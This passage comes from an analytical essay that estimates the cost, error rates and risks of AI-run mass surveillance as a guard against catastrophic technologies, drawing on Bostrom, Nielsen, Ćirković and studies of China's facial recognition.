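Prices since 2022 have mostly fallen more slowly than that. Nvidia's newer H100 does roughly three times as much AI work as the A100, so about 2.7 of them could replace the original eight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

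| H100 price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of one watcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | about $40,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | about $55,000 |
| Median without a long contract, 2026 | $3.39 | about $79,000 |
| Amazon, prepaid, October 2026 | $5.97 | about $139,000 |

The median comes from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), and the Amazon price from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Even if costs had fallen at the slowest historical rate, a watcher would have cost about $43,000 by 2026, and only the October 2025 rental price implies a cost that low. At the March 2026 price, the gap is still about 390-fold and would take another 10 to 33 years to close. The contracts differ and a shortage may be temporary, so four years of rental prices are a poor guide to the next three decades.

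The supply of chips is a tighter limit than money. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which could run about 7.6 million human-level AI watchers, or one for every thousand people. Giving each person a watcher would take about 21 billion H100-equivalents. At a kilowatt each, they would use roughly six times as much electricity as the world generates. Universal human-level monitoring therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper and the economy much larger, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to bring about both.

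Bostrom's system needs much less computing because its AI mainly has to tell suspicious activity from ordinary activity. At $10 an hour, $140 would buy 14 hours of human-level attention a year, or a little over two minutes a day. If a cheap program could have chosen the right two minutes, the human-level part would have been affordable in 2022. The cost of surveillance therefore depends heavily on how well the cheap program can tell plotters from everyone else.

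### Eight million false alarms

Suppose that 800 people, a tenth of the number in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, are preparing an attack in a world of 8 billion. A program that flags all 800 and 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only one in 10,000 of those flagged would be a plotter.

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 800 plotters among 8 billion people, even that standard would allow only 80,000 mistakes. The program's false-alarm rate could be no higher than 0.001%, a hundred times lower than 0.1%. The period also matters, because a program that wrongly flagged 0.1% of people every day would produce 8 million false alarms a day.

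Further checks would clear most of the innocent. If a second check had the same false-alarm rate and was independent of the first, about 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and a third such check would leave about eight. But each check could also clear real plotters. If each of the three detected 90% of plotters, about 217 of the 800 would be cleared. That might be tolerable if each could destroy one building, but not if any of them could start a pandemic that killed billions. The checks would also tend to make the same mistakes. For example, all of them would flag a vaccine researcher who orders dangerous microbes.

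An institution with loyal AI could tolerate far more false alarms than a human police force that had to send officers to every address. At the March 2026 price, an hour of human-level attention to each of 8 million people would cost about $50 million, and most of them might only have to answer a question through the tag. The institution would have more trouble measuring how many plotters it missed, because it would have few real cases on which to test the program.

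### What existing surveillance has achieved

No state watches its people this closely, but China's heavy use of facial recognition offers some evidence. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One city's police force ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

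Local agencies bought more public-security AI after unrest, especially in the following quarter. Simply comparing places could therefore mislead, because those with the most surveillance might also be the most restless. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that had already built up more public-security AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so general modernisation is unlikely to explain the result. Agencies that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted their staffing towards skilled desk jobs.

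This is good evidence that AI surveillance can reduce open unrest, though Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. It is much weaker evidence that surveillance can find a secret laboratory, because protesters gather in public, where cameras can identify them, while a covert programme avoids public places. Fewer protests might also mean that people were just as discontented but afraid to show it, which would make a ruler's opponents harder to recognise.

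The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract with a public-security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. A ruler who buys surveillance may therefore get better surveillance later, partly paid for by other customers.

Newer AI can combine many kinds of records as well as recognise faces. The computer scientist David Bader told The Hill (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of pieces of data used to be impractical but has become trivial. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says the cost and labour of mass surveillance have fallen dramatically, and warns that its spread is not confined to authoritarian states. Neither judgement is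 about how often a profile reveals a real plot.

### Measures short of watching everyone

A dominant institution would not need to monitor everyone to guard against most threats. Bostrom suggests beginning with partial measures in the fields where a "black ball" (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) seems most likely. These measures can be ranked by how many people they affect.

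| Measure | Threat it could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control of materials and equipment | Weapons that need something scarce, such as enriched uranium or AI chips | Common materials, and stocks hidden before the controls began |
| Screening of specialists | Attacks that need rare training or a job in a particular laboratory | People who change their aims later, or who get the expertise from AI |
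| Monitoring of selected sites | Misuse of known laboratories, reactors and data centres | Unregistered sites |
| Universal monitoring | Small groups using common materials and widely known methods | Hidden AI and robots, and preparations that look innocent |

A defensive challenge would usually need factories and weapons, so controlling materials and sites might be enough to prevent it. The same measures would stop most new nuclear programmes, but biology would need additional controls. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess their staff. Bostrom argues that people can escape such rules by moving to a country with laxer ones, and that the rules concentrate on samples when the danger lies increasingly in information.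 A world government could apply the same rules everywhere, but this would not solve the problem of dangerous information.

Keeping a dangerous skill rare reduces both the threat and the cost of guarding against it. If 800,000 people could build a certain weapon and one in a million of them was willing to use it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.8, with about a 55% chance of at least one. If everyone could build it, the expected number would be 8,000. Giving each of the 800,000 specialists a human-level AI watcher would cost about $44 billion a year at the March 2026 price and use a tenth of the world's AI chips. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 800 innocent specialists would come under suspicion, compared with 8 million people if everyone were monitored.

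These advantages would disappear if models newer than those in the biology trial let amateurs do the specialists' work. An institution that controlled access to such models could limit how many people can do that work, which might be cheaper than watching everyone who could otherwise do it.

The institution could also respond more mildly to suspicion. Bostrom mentions requiring only "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tag, or merely barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment they would need. Being unable to order DNA harms an innocent person much less than prison does, so the institution could act on weaker evidence. These measures would not help against a weapon that anyone could make at home, and would do little against cyberattacks by people who already had computers.

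### Is the world that vulnerable?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even without stronger policing or world government. He sees a range of positions between the two. No ordinary experiment can settle which is right, because they concern every technology people might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. A fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines.

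Nielsen nevertheless takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, and he imagines a planet whose inhabitants do not know it is vulnerable. The planet is covered in magnesium dust and has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in it, and anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example is not evidence about Earth. It shows why a long record of safety is only weakly reassuring, since the danger may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.

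In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as too random. He proposes mapping possible technologies so that researchers can recognise the dangerous ones and avoid them. With a reliable map, an institution could watch a few fields closely and leave everyone else alone. Attackers could also use the map, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information. The institution would therefore have to restrict access to it, as Szilard had to restrict his idea.

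### Whether surveillance would create more enemies

Ćirković also thinks surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. If policing gradually turned into totalitarian rule, it could radicalise more people, whose plots would seem to justify even stricter policing. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He recommends supplementing Bostrom's policies with deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements.

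A novel is not evidence of how large this effect would be, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to cancel out the benefit of surveillance. Suppose there would be 800 attackers without surveillance, and oppression raised that number to 8,000. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would get through, so surveillance would still have helped. If the police stopped only 90%, 800 would get through, as many as without surveillance. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would barely reduce the risk, which implies that doubling it would barely increase the risk. Both Ćirković's fear and his remedy therefore matter less for the most destructive technologies.

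Oppression by a dominant institution could create ordinary political rebels as well as people who want to destroy everything, and there could be millions of them. Most would pose no danger without weapons, but they could hide, fund or warn the few who were dangerous.

### Abuse and entrenched tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that building the system for later use would carry some of this danger from the start. He quotes a warning that police cameras in homes, activated only by warrant, might work properly for years and then come under the control of someone who used them against the public. His partial answer is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He adds that building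 a careful system in calm times might keep a government from building a cruder one in a crisis.

Nielsen asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are today. He observes that Apple knows more about him than East Germany's Stasi secret police knew about most citizens, yet serious abuse seems rare. He also finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems had so little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement.

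The comparison with Apple is less reassuring when applied to a dominant institution, because Apple's customers can buy another phone, and courts and journalists can investigate the company. Under a single world authority, the parties meant to approve each search independently might all depend on the authority that wanted to conduct it.

For now, AI suppliers can also resist. In early 2026 Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon in a dispute over using its models to monitor people in the United States, The Hill reported. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written from inside OpenAI, says that OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon excludes domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data. It adds that the public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's overreach if Edward Snowden, a contractor, had not exposed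 it. An institution with its own loyal AI would have no supplier to refuse it and no whistleblower among its staff. The AI's loyalty would prevent petty abuse, such as a junior official spying on a neighbour, but would leave the system more open to abuse by whoever set its goals.

### Chilled dissent

People under constant observation might hold back their opinions even if an institution run by loyal AI had no need to suppress those opinions. Bostrom expects that if everything is on the record, many people will become more guarded and conventional. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of whether chatbots help with surveillance projects, cites a similar warning that people censor themselves when they believe someone is monitoring them. A system with 8 million false alarms would give people good reason to avoid anything unusual, since they couldn't be sure which joke or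 chemistry question would attract attention.

Bostrom also argues that less crime could mean lighter punishments and more trust between strangers, and he thinks that at $140 a person the system would plausibly save money. But the savings would come from using it against ordinary crime, so it would no longer be reserved for the rare acts that nearly everyone condemns. If the institution wanted to preserve democratic voting or moral reflection, self-censorship would be a serious problem, because both depend on people being willing to say that the majority is wrong.

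### A population that needs no watching

Rulers might eventually avoid the expense by designing a population that never wants to rebel. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers this a more likely form of dictatorship after AGI than one whose subjects secretly hate the regime. But he says surveillance would be unnecessary only if the ruler were certain of their loyalty, which would be hard to achieve. If the design failed in one person in a billion, a population of 8 billion would include eight potential rebels. That would hardly matter if rebellion took an army, but it could be fatal if one person could destroy everything. A flaw in a shared design could also turn a large part of the population against the ruler at once. Checking for such flaws would be much like checking the loyalty of the institution's own AI, but on a population that might be far larger. The method also wouldn't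 affect people born before it existed, so the ruler would still have to watch them during the early decades, when human-level watchers would cost the most.
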